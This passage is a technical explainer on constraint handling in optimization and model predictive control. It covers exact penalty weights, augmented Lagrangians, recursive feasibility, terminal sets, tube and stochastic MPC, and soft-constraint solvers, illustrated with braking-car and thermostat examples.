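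Suppose the landlord caps the thermostat at 19 degrees, a health rule requires at least 21, and the tenant's discomfort is again (x − 23)². The penalty is a for each degree above the cap and b for each degree below the minimum. Between 19 and 21, raising the setting by one degree adds a to the total penalty and subtracts b from it.

| Weight on the cap (a) | Weight on the minimum (b) | Setting chosen |
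|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 21 |
| 16 | 10 | 20 |
| 160 | 100 | 19 |

With equal weights, the total penalty is the same at every setting from 19 to 21 degrees, so the tenant's preference for warmth determines the setting, and only the cap is broken. With weights of 16 and 10, both limits are broken by one degree. Multiplying both weights by ten keeps their ratio but moves the setting to 19, because the tenant's discomfort now matters much less relative to the penalty. So a designer who raises all the weights together to enforce the limits more strictly may only change which of them is broken.

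An algorithm that raises the weight until the violation disappears will never stop on such a problem, and it may not stop on a feasible one either. De Marchi and Themelis assume that a feasible point exists and prove that their algorithm, run with positive tolerances, either returns a point that approximately satisfies the optimality conditions or runs forever with a growing weight and a violation above the tolerance. In the second case, every accumulation point of the iterates satisfies a weak first-order condition for minimizing the total violation.

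One example is minimizing √|x| subject to x ≤ −1. The solution is x = −1, but the objective has a dip at x = 0 whose sides become infinitely steep. This steepness outweighs any finite penalty, so x = 0 is a local minimizer of the penalized problem at every weight, even though it violates the constraint by 1.

Ramirez and colleagues suggest that a multiplier that never stops growing during training often indicates a constraint that cannot be satisfied. This is a useful warning, but the multiplier would also keep growing in the problem with the constraint x² ≤ 0, which has a solution. An engineer who sees a weight or multiplier grow without end has to check separately whether the limits conflict, the algorithm is stuck, or the solution has no multiplier.

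### Kinks and poor conditioning

The remaining difficulties are numerical and can arise even when a finite weight is exact. One is the kink in the L1 penalty. An algorithm that moves in proportion to the slope takes smaller steps near the minimum of a smooth function, because the slope shrinks to zero there, but near a kink the slope can stay large. In the earlier problem of minimizing (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, a penalty weight of 10 gives a slope of −2 just below the solution and +8 just above it. Starting from x = 0.9 with a step of 0.1 times the slope, the algorithm moves to 1.12 and then back to about 0.30. To settle at 1, it has to keep shortening its steps. Larger weights cause larger jumps, so setting the weight far higher than necessary, as a precaution, makes the problem harder to solve.

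Solvers that accept constraints can avoid the kink with a slack variable, while others smooth it. De Marchi and Themelis combine the L1 penalty with a *barrier*, a term that rises to infinity as a point approaches a limit from inside. The combined function follows the barrier until its slope equals the penalty weight and then continues as a straight line. It is therefore smooth and also finite beyond the limit, so the algorithm can start from an infeasible point. As the algorithm reduces the barrier's strength, the function approaches the L1 penalty, including its kink.

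The quadratic penalty has no kink, but the very large weights it needs lead to *poor conditioning*. A problem is poorly conditioned if its objective curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. For example, minimizing (x₁ − 2)² + (x₂ − 2)² subject to x₁ ≤ 1 with a quadratic penalty of weight 999 gives a curvature of 2,000 in x₁ beyond the limit and 2 in x₂. Gradient descent with a fixed step size changes each variable by a fixed multiple of the slope. If that multiple is larger than 0.001, x₁ overshoots further with each step as long as it stays beyond the limit. At 0.001, each step removes only 0.2% of the remaining error in x₂, so halving that error takes about 350 steps. Methods that also use the curvature are less affected, but they must solve linear systems that become more sensitive to rounding errors as the weight grows.

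### The Maratos effect

The Maratos effect concerns algorithms that converge very quickly near a solution if they can take full steps, such as the common method *sequential quadratic programming*. At each step, this method solves a simpler problem with linear approximations of the constraints and a quadratic objective that also accounts for the constraints' curvature. It often accepts the resulting step only if an L1 penalty function decreases enough.

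On a curved constraint, this test can reject very good steps. For example, suppose we minimize −x₁ subject to x₁² + x₂² = 1. The solution is (1, 0), with a multiplier of 1/2. From (0.9950, 0.0998), a point on the circle about 0.1 from the solution, an algorithm with the correct multiplier steps to (1.0050, 0.0005), which is about twenty times closer. But the step is straight and leaves the circle, so the violation rises from 0 to about 0.01, while the objective improves by only about 0.01. At any weight above 1, the penalized total goes up and the algorithm rejects the step. It then has to take shorter steps and loses its fast convergence. The step would still reduce the total at a weight between the exactness threshold of 1/2 and 1, so the trouble in this problem comes from setting the weight too far above the threshold.

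Burke mentions two remedies. The *watchdog technique* lets the total rise temporarily and returns to an earlier point if the total doesn't soon fall again. A *second-order correction* adds a small step back towards the curved constraint before the algorithm applies the test.

Another approach is to use an exact penalty without a kink. Roger Fletcher proposed one in 1970 for equality constraints. It looks like the Lagrangian, but it recalculates the multipliers at every x from the slopes of the objective and constraints there. Each evaluation therefore requires solving a system of linear equations, which researchers long considered too much computation. *Implementing a Smooth Exact Penalty Function for General Constrained Nonlinear Optimization* (Estrin, Friedlander and colleagues, 2020) extends a smooth version to problems that also have bounds on the variables, which covers general inequalities.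 It shows that the method's main computations take no more work than those of sequential quadratic programming. The penalty weight has a finite threshold, but the method assumes that the slopes of the active constraints are linearly independent. The constraint x² ≤ 0 fails this condition because its slope at the solution is zero.

### Augmented Lagrangian methods

An *augmented Lagrangian* adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian and learns the multiplier in rounds. Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell each published the idea in 1969. For the problem of minimizing (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the function to minimize while the constraint is active is

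(x − 2)² + λ(x − 1) + μ(x − 1)²

where λ is now an estimate of the multiplier. After each minimization, the algorithm adds 2μ(x − 1), the slope of the quadratic penalty at the new x, to λ. For an inequality, it also keeps λ from falling below zero. Starting from λ = 0 with the weight μ fixed at 9, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Estimate λ | Minimizer x | Weight a quadratic penalty alone needs for the same x |
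|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.01 | 99 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 1.001 | 999 |

Each round reduces the violation tenfold while the weight stays at 9. The violation shrinks because the linear term balances more of the objective's slope at the limit as λ approaches 2, the true multiplier. This leaves less for the quadratic term, which can balance the slope only by allowing some violation. The algorithm thus avoids both the kink and the very large weight, but it has to solve several problems instead of one.

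The quadratic term also helps in the cosine example, where the ordinary Lagrangian is concave in x and the solution is therefore a local maximum of it even with the correct multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues report that moving x downhill on this Lagrangian while adjusting the multiplier according to the violation either oscillates or stops at an end of the interval. At ε = 0.5 with the correct multiplier, adding μ(sin x − 0.5)² makes the solution a local minimizer once μ is above about 0.77. It becomes the global minimizer only at about 2.31, so the local and global thresholds still differ. *A Unified Approach to the Global Exactness of Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian* (2017) reduces the study of global exactness, for both penalty functions and augmented Lagrangians, to their behaviour near the global solutions.

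In their own runs, Ramirez and colleagues use damped multiplier updates, which respond to both the current violation and accumulated past violations and are equivalent to an augmented Lagrangian method. Starting from x = 0.5, these runs reached the constrained solution at every limit tested, from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.8. They did not converge without enough damping, so the user still has to choose other settings in place of the penalty weight.

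Augmented Lagrangian methods also depend on the existence of a multiplier to which their estimates can converge. The problem with x² ≤ 0 has no multiplier, so at a fixed penalty weight the estimate keeps growing, roughly as the cube root of the number of multiplier updates. De Marchi and Themelis note that these methods are also sensitive to the initial multiplier estimates and need safeguards to converge from arbitrary starting points. On their own example without a multiplier, the augmented Lagrangian solver they tested reached the required tolerance but took more work than their penalty-barrier algorithm.

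## Why can a controller with hard constraints run out of admissible actions?

A predictive controller solves a new optimization problem at every step, and its earlier actions affect whether that problem has a solution. It can satisfy every constraint now and still bring the system to a state where no permitted action satisfies them all. A controller is *recursively feasible* if having a solution now guarantees that it will have one at every later step. The basic MPC loop does not guarantee this.

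### A car that brakes too late

For example, a car on a straight road must not pass the 10-metre mark, so the hard constraint on its position p is p ≤ 10. In each one-second step, the car moves from p to p + v, where v is its speed in m/s, and the controller can raise the speed by 1 m/s, lower it by 1 m/s or leave it unchanged. The controller's objective is to hold 4 m/s, and its horizon is two steps.

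At p = 0 and v = 4, the best plan is to cruise. This takes the car to 4 m and then 8 m, both within the limit, so the controller cruises. At p = 4 and v = 4, the next position is 8 m whatever the controller does, because a change of speed only affects the step after. Even with full braking, the position after that is 11 m, which is past the limit, so the problem has no solution.

| Time (s) | Braking at once: position, speed | Cruising for one second, then braking: position, speed |
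|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| 1 | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |
| 2 | 7, 2 | 8, 3 |
| 3 | 9, 1 | 11, 2 |
| 4 | 10, 0 | 13, 1 |
| 5 | 10, 0 | 14, 0 |

At the start, full braking would have been just enough to stop within the limit. One second later, it overruns the limit by 4 m. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) shows the same failure in a simulation with a five-step horizon, where the controller's problem has a solution for five steps and then has none.

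### The viability kernel

Full braking from speed v covers v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 metres, so a car at position p that brakes fully from now on stops at p + v(v + 1)/2. The states for which this stopping point is at most 10 form the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which the car can respect the limit for ever. Full braking leaves the stopping point unchanged, but each second of cruising moves it v metres further. One second of cruising from p = 0 at 4 m/s moves it from 10 to 14, which explains the overrun of 4 m.

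In *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann define the feasible set for horizon N as the states with an admissible plan of N steps. The viability kernel is the same set for an infinite horizon. A finite-horizon feasible set always contains the kernel but can be larger, so a controller may find a plan when failure is already certain. At p = 3 and v = 4, for example, the two-step controller finds an admissible plan through 7 m and 10 m, although the car can't stop before 13 m.

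If the state is outside the kernel, no controller can keep the limit. Kerrigan, in *Robust constraint satisfaction*, states that the constraints can hold for all time if and only if the initial state lies in an invariant set, meaning a set of allowed states that the system need never leave. Inside the kernel, a better controller can prevent the failure, but it may have little choice. Boccia and colleagues prove that, for linear systems with a bounded convex set of constraints, every admissible path from the edge of the kernel stays on the edge until it touches a limit. The car behaves the same way, since at p = 0 and v = 4 only full braking is safe.

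### Failures that the plan did not predict

Even a controller with a sufficient horizon can lose feasibility if the system does not move as predicted. Afonso and Galvão list model error, external disturbances, measurement noise and faults as causes in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*. If the car brakes from p = 0 and v = 4 but a gust carries it half a metre too far in the first second, it will stop at 10.5 m. If instead the road is wet and the brakes remove only 0.8 m/s per second, it will stop at 12 m.

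A change of *setpoint*, the target the controller steers towards, can also make the problem infeasible, even if the model is exact. Many controllers require each plan to end at or near the target, and a new target may be too far away to reach within the horizon. Engineers have several remedies that keep the state constraints hard for at least part of the plan.

### Terminal sets

A *terminal set* is a set in which the plan must end, chosen so that a known controller can keep the system inside it. For the car, the viability kernel can serve as the terminal set. A two-step plan from p = 0 and v = 4 must then end with p + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 10. Cruising for one second and then braking ends at 8 m and 3 m/s, where the left side is 14, so this plan is not allowed. Braking twice ends at 7 m and 2 m/s, where the left side is exactly 10, so this plan is allowed. The controller therefore brakes, even though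 its horizon is as short as before.

The general argument, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets it out, is as follows:

1. The controller has a plan that respects every limit and ends in the terminal set. It applies the first input.
2. If the model is exact, the system moves to the state that the plan predicted, so the remaining inputs are still admissible.
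3. The known controller supplies one more input, which keeps the end of the plan inside the terminal set.
4. The new problem therefore has at least one admissible plan, and the optimizer can only improve on it.

The argument assumes that the constraints do not change, and it requires a terminal set. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) describes suitable sets as extremely hard, if not impossible, to compute for nonlinear systems. One alternative is to require the plan to end at rest, which is easy to specify but can greatly reduce the set of workable starting states. A two-step plan can stop the car only from 2 m/s or less, so this controller has no solution at 4 m/s, even though the car can stop in time.

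Another option is to approximate the set. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that an approximate set may lack the property that step 3 requires. Suppose an engineer estimates the car's braking distance as 2v, which is correct at 3 m/s but 2 m too short at 4 m/s. The state p = 2, v = 4 satisfies p + 2v ≤ 10. One second of full braking leads to p = 6, v = 3, which violates it, so the problem becomes infeasible. A heavily penalized slack on the terminal constraint would restore a solution, in the hope that the constraint can hold again later, but here the car would still stop at 12 m, past the 10 m limit.

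For linear systems, engineers can often enlarge the set of workable starting states by choosing a gentler terminal controller. Ding and Rossiter, in *Compromises between feasibility and performance within linear MPC*, computed this controller using an input weight ten times that in the actual objective. In tests on systems with two to four state variables, workable states in some directions extended up to five times further from the target. Performance near the target was almost the same.

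### Longer horizons

A long enough horizon can replace the terminal set. For a car that starts at p = 0 or beyond and never reverses, a four-step horizon is enough from every state in the kernel, but the required length grows with speed. If the limit is 210 m away and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, full braking stops it exactly at the limit. A 15-step horizon still permits one second of cruising first, because the plan then ends at 209 m. The car is still moving there and will overrun the limit by 20 m, even under full braking.

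Boccia and colleagues prove that, for linear systems with convex bounded constraints, some finite horizon is long enough for any closed set of states strictly inside the kernel. The objective must penalize distance from the target, and the required horizon can grow rapidly as the states approach the kernel's edge. A longer horizon also adds variables and constraints at every step, and, as Afonso and Galvão note, it cannot remove every infeasibility. At p = 4 and v = 4, for example, the car cannot stop in time however long the horizon is.

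A cost can sometimes replace the terminal constraint. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) use a controller that plans N steps, adds a tail of M more steps, and multiplies the tail's cost by a weight λ. They assume that the tail's optimal cost falls along the controlled path throughout a region Ω around the target. Let d be a lower bound on the cost of a step outside Ω, and β the tail cost at the edge of Ω.

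They show that an optimal plan whose first N steps end outside Ω never enters Ω during those steps, so it costs more than Nd + λβ. If the optimal cost from a state is no higher than this bound, the first N steps must therefore end in Ω, although no constraint requires it. Recursive feasibility then follows much as it does with an explicit terminal set. Raising λ enlarges the region with this guarantee. As with an exact penalty, a finite weight is enough to include any given state that the controller can bring close enough to the target in N steps. The analysis assumes an exact model and a long enough tail.

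### Tightened constraints and tubes

If disturbances have a known maximum size, the controller can plan with stricter limits than the real ones. Suppose gusts can carry the moving car up to 0.5 m too far each second. After k seconds the total error can be 0.5k metres, so the plan must satisfy p ≤ 10 − 0.5k at step k. Stopping from 3 m/s takes three seconds and 6 m, plus up to 1.5 m of error. Stopping from 4 m/s takes 10 m, plus up to 2 m of error, so the controller with tightened constraints rejects the state p = 0 and v = 4, even though the car could stop in time from there on a calm day.

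These margins keep growing along the plan because the calculation ignores later corrections. *Tube MPC* accounts for them. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems with Unbounded Additive Uncertainties* (Li, Li and He, 2021) describes the usual construction, which splits the state into a planned part and an error. The optimizer chooses the plan, and a fixed feedback rule reduces the error. If this rule halves the error each second and gusts add at most 0.5 m per second, the error never exceeds 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 1 m. The actual position then stays in a tube of radius 1 m around the plan, so a planned limit of 9 m is enough at every step.

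The feedback rule needs part of the actuator's range. If corrections can take up to 0.3 m/s of speed change per second, the plan can use only the remaining 0.7, and its stopping distance from 4 m/s rises from 10 m to 13.5 m. Tube MPC also prepares for worst cases that may be very rare. Li and colleagues give this as the reason for methods that use the probabilities of disturbances instead.

*Once upon a time step* (2023) takes a narrower approach to robust design. It derives conditions for recursive feasibility from the disturbance and model error of a single step, and requires only that admissible inputs exist at the next step. The allowance for disturbances must still be large enough, so Zeilinger and colleagues suggest tightening constraints to cover disturbances up to an expected size and using soft constraints to handle larger ones.

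### Artificial references

When a new target is too far away, the controller can temporarily aim for a closer one. Dughman and Rossiter review several versions of this idea in *A survey of guaranteeing feasibility and stability in MPC during target changes*. In the version by Limón and colleagues, the optimizer chooses both the inputs and an *artificial reference*, a steady state that it can reach within the horizon. The objective penalizes deviations from the artificial reference and that reference's distance from the real target.

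Suppose the car stands at p = 0, the target is 9 m, and a four-step plan must end at rest. From standstill, the car can travel at most 4 m in four steps and stop, so no such plan can end at the target. If the controller can instead plan to stop at an artificial reference, with a large enough penalty on its distance from the real target, it chooses a reference of 4 m and starts to accelerate. One second later the furthest reachable stopping point is 6 m, and a second after that it is 9 m. From then on the artificial reference equals the real target.

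The optimizer can choose the reference, so the set of workable states does not depend on the real target. This reduces performance somewhat, because the objective measures the plan against a temporary target and includes an extra term. Dughman and Rossiter report that a suitable choice of this term can recover the lost optimality near the target. They also describe work by Shead and colleagues showing that, with model error, a controller may settle at the wrong steady state when the real target is unreachable.

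A closely related device, the *feasibility governor*, adjusts the target outside the optimizer. Convens, Liao-McPherson and colleagues, in *A Terminal State Feasibility Governor for Real-Time Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use one to keep a short-horizon controller recursively feasible for any target. Neither method helps a car that is already going too fast to stop in time.

### Backup plans

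The controller can store the unused inputs of each plan as a backup. In *Input-To-State Stabilization of Low-Complexity Model Predictive Controllers for Linear Systems*, Schildbach, Zeilinger and colleagues combine the stored sequence with the output of a fast controller that need not stabilize the system by itself.

A backup plan works well if the optimizer merely runs out of time. If the stored plan is to brake four times, the car can brake again without a new solution. But the plan must end in a safe state. The original two-step plan ends at 8 m with the car still moving at 4 m/s, so it cannot serve as a backup.

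The stored plan also assumes that the system is where the model predicted. If a gust has carried the car to 4.5 m instead of 4 m, the stored inputs stop it at 10.5 m. Some stochastic controllers still continue from the predicted state when their problem has no solution at the measured one. Li and colleagues note that this discards the latest measurement, and that choosing between the two starting states can require solving two problems per step. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object that the guarantee then applies to a fictitious state. They compare this to relying on odds of a puncture calculated before the trip when the tyre is already flat. I find this objection convincing for a limit that must hold from now on, though a probability calculated at the start can still be correct as an average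 over many trips.

### Dropping constraints early in the horizon

The *minimal-time approach* removes the state constraints from the first part of the plan and keeps them hard afterwards. Afonso and Galvão's algorithm first solves the problem without state constraints and finds the time step from which the solution satisfies them all. It then solves the problem with the constraints starting one step earlier each time, until the problem becomes infeasible, and uses the last feasible plan. The input limits stay hard throughout.

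Suppose the car is at p = 4 with v = 4, can reverse, and has a horizon longer than eight steps. If it brakes fully and then reverses, it reaches 14 m and returns to 8 m at step 8, the earliest step from which the position limit can hold again. The two-step horizon contains no such step. If the controller then drops the position limit altogether, its best plan is to keep cruising at 4 m/s past the 10-metre mark.

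In a simulation by Afonso and Galvão, a system that started outside its limits returned to them sooner with this approach than with a quadratic slack penalty. But the basic method is not designed to reduce the size of the violation in the meantime, and Zeilinger and colleagues warn that the violation can become large and that the method has no setting to adjust it. A version by Scokaert and Rawlings reduces the peak violation as a secondary objective. Slack penalties instead apply to the excess at every step, and some industrial controllers relax constraints in order of priority.

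### Disturbances without a bound

Every method that guarantees hard state constraints needs a limit on how far the next state can be from its prediction. A normally distributed disturbance has no such limit. Suppose the controller holds the car 2 m short of the mark, and each second an independent gust displaces it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The probability of passing the mark in any one second is about 1 in 32,000, so on average this happens once every nine hours. If the controller holds the car 3 m short instead, it happens about once every 32 years.

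No finite margin reduces the probability of a violation to zero. If that probability stays above some positive number ε at every step, the probability of n steps without a violation is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Paulson, Buehler and colleagues (2015), in *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints*, state that unbounded disturbances almost surely drive the state out of any bounded set. A terminal set or tube cannot contain such disturbances, and a longer horizon does not make them smaller. Once the state is outside its limits, no input can satisfy a hard constraint on the current state. If the constraint applies only from the next step, the state may still be too far outside the limits to return in one step with the available inputs.

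Methods that guarantee a solution at every step under these disturbances therefore relax the guarantee that the state constraints always hold. Paulson and colleagues keep hard limits on the inputs but replace the state limits with *chance constraints*, which require the limits to hold with at least a given probability. Even chance constraints may be impossible to meet from some states, so Paulson and colleagues soften them with an exact penalty. *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) limits a discounted sum of future violation probabilities and adjusts this limit at every step so that a solution exists. Fiacchini and colleagues enlarge the constraint sets when the measured state makes this necessary and penalize the enlargement. They prove that the expected need for enlargement vanishes over time. *A model predictive control framework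 with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) guarantees only a bound on the violation.

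## How do slack penalties make a soft-constrained controller exact?

A soft-constrained controller always has a plan, because slack variables absorb any violation it cannot avoid. It is exact if it returns the same plan as the hard-constrained controller whenever that controller has one. This requires the weight on the linear term of the slack penalty to exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier at every state where the hard-constrained controller has a plan.

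### The soft-constrained problem

With one slack sₖᵢ for each limit i and each step k of the plan, the problem is:

minimize Σ q(xₖ, uₖ) + ρ·Σ sₖᵢ + μ·Σ sₖᵢ²

subject to:

- The plan starts from the measured state and follows the model.
- Every input uₖ stays in the permitted set U.
- gᵢ(xₖ) ≤ sₖᵢ and sₖᵢ ≥ 0 for every i and k.

A ten-step plan for a room with an upper and a lower temperature limit has 20 slacks. The input limits have no slacks, so they remain hard constraints.

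*Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) uses this mixed penalty and notes that it is exact if the linear weight ρ is large enough. The squared term has zero slope at zero violation, so it affects only the size of violations and does not change how large ρ must be.

To see what each penalty term does, suppose the controller minimizes (x − a)² subject to x ≤ 1, where a stands for the measured state. When a > 1, the solution is x = 1 and the multiplier is 2(a − 1). The table gives the violation under three penalties.

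| a | Multiplier | Linear term only, ρ = 6 | Both terms, ρ = 6 and μ = 1 | Squared term only, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

A linear weight of 6 is exact up to a = 4, with or without the squared term. At a = 5 the multiplier is 8, which is larger than the weight, so the solution exceeds the limit by 1 even though a feasible solution exists. Adding the squared term halves this violation. If a can be arbitrarily large, no finite weight is exact for every a.

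The measured state enters a real controller's problem in much the same way. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023), in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, describe the standard use of a linear model to write each predicted state in terms of the measured state and the planned inputs. A limit on a predicted state then becomes a limit on the inputs whose position depends on the measured state. With a quadratic cost, the result is a *multiparametric quadratic program*, a family of quadratic problems, one for each measured state. Each problem has its own multipliers and therefore its own threshold.

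### A weight for every feasible state

Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, require the weight to exceed the threshold at every feasible state and propose a way to calculate a lower bound for it. The calculation looks for the largest multiplier that can occur at any feasible state. It treats the state, the plan and the multipliers as unknowns and requires them to satisfy the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, which characterize the solution of a convex quadratic program with linear constraints:

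1. The plan respects every limit.
2. No multiplier is negative.
3. The Lagrangian has zero slope in the planned inputs.
4. For each limit, either the multiplier is zero or the limit is active.

The first three conditions are linear here, but the fourth makes the search nonconvex. The designer can make the fourth linear too by fixing in advance which limits are active. A linear program can then find the largest multiplier for that combination. The designer repeats this for every combination and takes the largest result.

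In the one-variable problem, suppose a ≤ 5. If the limit is inactive, the multiplier is 0. If it is active, x = 1 and the multiplier is 2(a − 1), which is at most 8. Any weight above 8 is therefore exact for every a ≤ 5.

The number of combinations grows quickly. A plan with 10 inputs and 40 limits has 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Barring degenerate cases, at most 10 limits can be active at once, which still leaves about 1.2 billion combinations. Falsone and colleagues report that Kerrigan and Maciejowski considered their method computationally intensive and only hinted at ways to shorten the list.

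Paulson and colleagues note another obstacle, that a designer may have no explicit description of the feasible states. They point to a more conservative bound that can be computed by solving a finite number of linear programs. Morten Hovd and Florin Stoican (2014) instead used mixed-integer programming, with yes-or-no variables that mark which limits are active. A solver can often rule out many combinations without checking each one, although the computation still grows exponentially in the worst case.

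### Letting the weight go to infinity

Falsone and colleagues avoid choosing a weight for the L1 penalty by treating it as a parameter, alongside the measured state, and solving the softened problem for all values of both. The solution divides the space of states and weights into finitely many regions. In each region, the plan is a linear function of the state and weight, plus a constant.

For the problem with one variable, the regions are:

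- If a ≤ 1, then x = a.
- If a is above 1 but no more than 1 + ρ/2, then x = 1.
- If a is above 1 + ρ/2, then x = a − ρ/2.

In the first two regions, the weight can increase without limit and the point stays in the same region. In the third, a large enough increase moves the point into the second. Falsone and colleagues keep only the regions where the weight can increase without limit, and delete the boundaries that depend on the weight. Here this leaves x = a for a ≤ 1 and x = 1 for a > 1, which is the hard-constrained solution.

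They prove that the formulas in the remaining regions never contain the weight. If one did, raising the weight would eventually move the plan outside the bounded set that the hard constraints allow. The resulting rule covers every state from which the controller can meet the hard constraints. Where the controller can also meet the soft limits, the rule gives an optimal hard-constrained plan. Elsewhere, among the plans that minimize the total violation, it picks the one with the lowest value of the original objective.

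Their example is a moving mass with a hard limit of 1 on acceleration and a soft limit of 1 on speed in either direction. The controller plans three steps ahead to steer it to a target position. The hard-constrained problem has a solution only if the speed is at most 2. From a feasible start, the new rule and the hard-constrained controller produced identical paths. From a speed of 4.5, the first three plans had to violate the speed limit, and every later plan stayed within it.

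No single finite weight could do this for every feasible state in such a problem. In a two-step version, suppose the mass moves towards the target at the speed limit from a distance d of at least 2. The multiplier is 2(d − 2), because exceeding the speed limit lowers the objective more when the mass is further away. It is 16 at a distance of 10 and 196 at a distance of 100. Because the position is unbounded, the multiplier is too. The designer would have to restrict the starting positions before Kerrigan and Maciejowski's bound could give a finite number.

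The method requires a large calculation in advance. In the worst case, softening n limits multiplies the bound on the number of regions by the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. That factor is 924 for the six soft limits in the example and about 138 billion for 20. The method must also compute the complete solution, including the regions it then discards. It therefore suits small controllers that store their solution as a table, a technique called *explicit MPC*.

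### Weights that are too small or too large

Many designers tune the weight by hand. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* says that designers usually choose how far to soften a limit by trial and error. A weight that is too small causes avoidable violations, as at a = 5 above. These can be hard to notice in tests because they may not appear until the controller reaches a state whose multiplier exceeds the weight.

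A very large weight can cause numerical problems. Paulson and colleagues warn that beyond some weight the optimizer can no longer resolve changes in the original objective. In single-precision arithmetic, which has about seven significant digits, a penalty of one million hides differences in the objective smaller than about 0.06. This matters most when some violation is unavoidable, because the penalty is then large for every plan and the optimizer can't distinguish a smooth plan from a rough one with the same violation. Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure*, also note that when the limits cannot all hold, the weight affects the problem's conditioning and thus the solver's performance.

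A large linear penalty term can also harm the plant's dynamics, as an example in *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows. The paper's remedy is to first check whether the constraints can be satisfied, then solve a control problem that uses the result.

The weights also need not be equal. The proof of the exact penalty theorem treats each constraint separately, so each slack's weight only has to exceed the multiplier of its own constraint. In *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights*, Hovd and Braatz (2004) vary the weights over the plan for plants with an *inverse response*, whose output first moves the wrong way after the input changes. They report better control than with the usual penalties.

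### Smooth penalties

Slack variables enlarge the problem, and a controller may have only milliseconds to solve it. Richards (2013), in *Fast Model Predictive Control with Soft Constraints*, removes them by putting a smoothed version of the L1 penalty directly into the objective. For a limit g(x) ≤ 0 and a weight ρ, the smoothed penalty is

(ρ/κ)·log(1 + exp(κ·g(x)))

where κ sets how sharply the curve bends. Well inside the limit, the penalty is almost zero. Well beyond it, the penalty is almost ρ·g(x). As κ grows, the curve approaches the L1 penalty.

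Richards acknowledges that smoothing gives up exactness. At the limit, the smoothed penalty has a slope of ρ/2 instead of a jump from 0 to ρ. In the one-variable problem with ρ = 6 and Richards's value of κ = 10, the multiplier is 5 at a = 3.5. An L1 penalty of weight 6 would give x = 1 there, but the smoothed penalty gives about 1.13. At a = 2, the smoothed solution stops short of the limit, at about 0.94. The solution exceeds the limit whenever the multiplier is above half the weight. Doubling an exact weight would therefore prevent the violation here, but it would keep the controller further from the limit than necessary.

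Richards compared slacks with a smoothed penalty in a simulation of a moving mass with soft limits on speed and force. A constant disturbance that the model did not include ensured that some limits would be violated. The solver improves each plan in a fixed number of *Newton iterations*, steps that use the slope and curvature of the objective. With slacks, control was good at ten iterations but much worse at eight, and the solver failed to converge at seven or fewer. With the smoothed penalty, control was still good at five.

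For similar control quality, the complete simulation took just under 4 seconds with smoothing and 12 seconds with slacks. Smoothing was faster because it needed fewer iterations. When both methods ran the same number of iterations, and that number was six or more, smoothing was slower, probably because it evaluates exponentials. Richards treats total running time as only a crude measure of solving time, and the comparison covers a single small system, so the threefold speed-up may not carry over to others.

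### Faster solvers that stay exact

More recent solvers reduce computing time without changing the penalty. Each slack appears only in its own constraints, so a solver can eliminate it separately with little computation. *Efficient solvers for soft constrained MPC* uses this structure, and slacks on the states add only a linear term to the solver's operation count.

Nouwens, Paulides and Heemels (2023), in *Accelerating soft-constrained MPC for linear systems through online constraint removal*, instead delete constraints that cannot affect the answer. At each time step, their method proceeds as follows:

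1. It takes a candidate plan, for instance one based on the previous solution.
2. It sets each slack to the amount by which the candidate exceeds the corresponding limit, which makes the candidate admissible.
3. It uses the candidate to calculate an ellipsoid that must contain the optimal plan.
4. It removes constraints that the ellipsoid shows to be irrelevant and solves the smaller problem.

Softening helps in the second step, because a hard-constrained controller cannot turn an arbitrary plan into an admissible one. The smaller problem has the same solution as the full one, so the controller behaves the same way. On a two-dimensional model of heat transport with 2,030 constraints, the method was about a thousand times faster. It would help less on a problem with few constraints, because there would be fewer to remove.

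Gracia and colleagues keep the kink without using slacks. Their controller plans towards an artificial reference, and their solver uses the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), which splits each iteration into two easier problems. The first contains the model and the quadratic cost, and amounts to solving linear equations. The second contains the penalties and separates into problems with one variable each. These resemble the problem with *a* above, so a short formula with a few cases can handle the kink without a general search. Computing time per iteration grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

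They also soften more constraints than usual. Only the first input has hard limits, while later inputs may exceed the actuator's range for a penalty. The controller discards those later inputs, so the actuator never receives a command it cannot carry out. But a plan can rely on future braking that the real brakes cannot deliver, unless the penalty weights are large enough to prevent this.

A softened problem always has a solution, but the controller must compute it before the next time step. Some researchers therefore design solvers with a known worst-case running time. *A Parallel Vector-form LDLᵀ Decomposition for Accelerating Execution-time-certified ℓ₁-penalty Soft-constrained MPC* (2024) speeds up such a solver for L1 penalties by computing its matrix factorization in parallel.

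### Exact plans and the car that brakes too late

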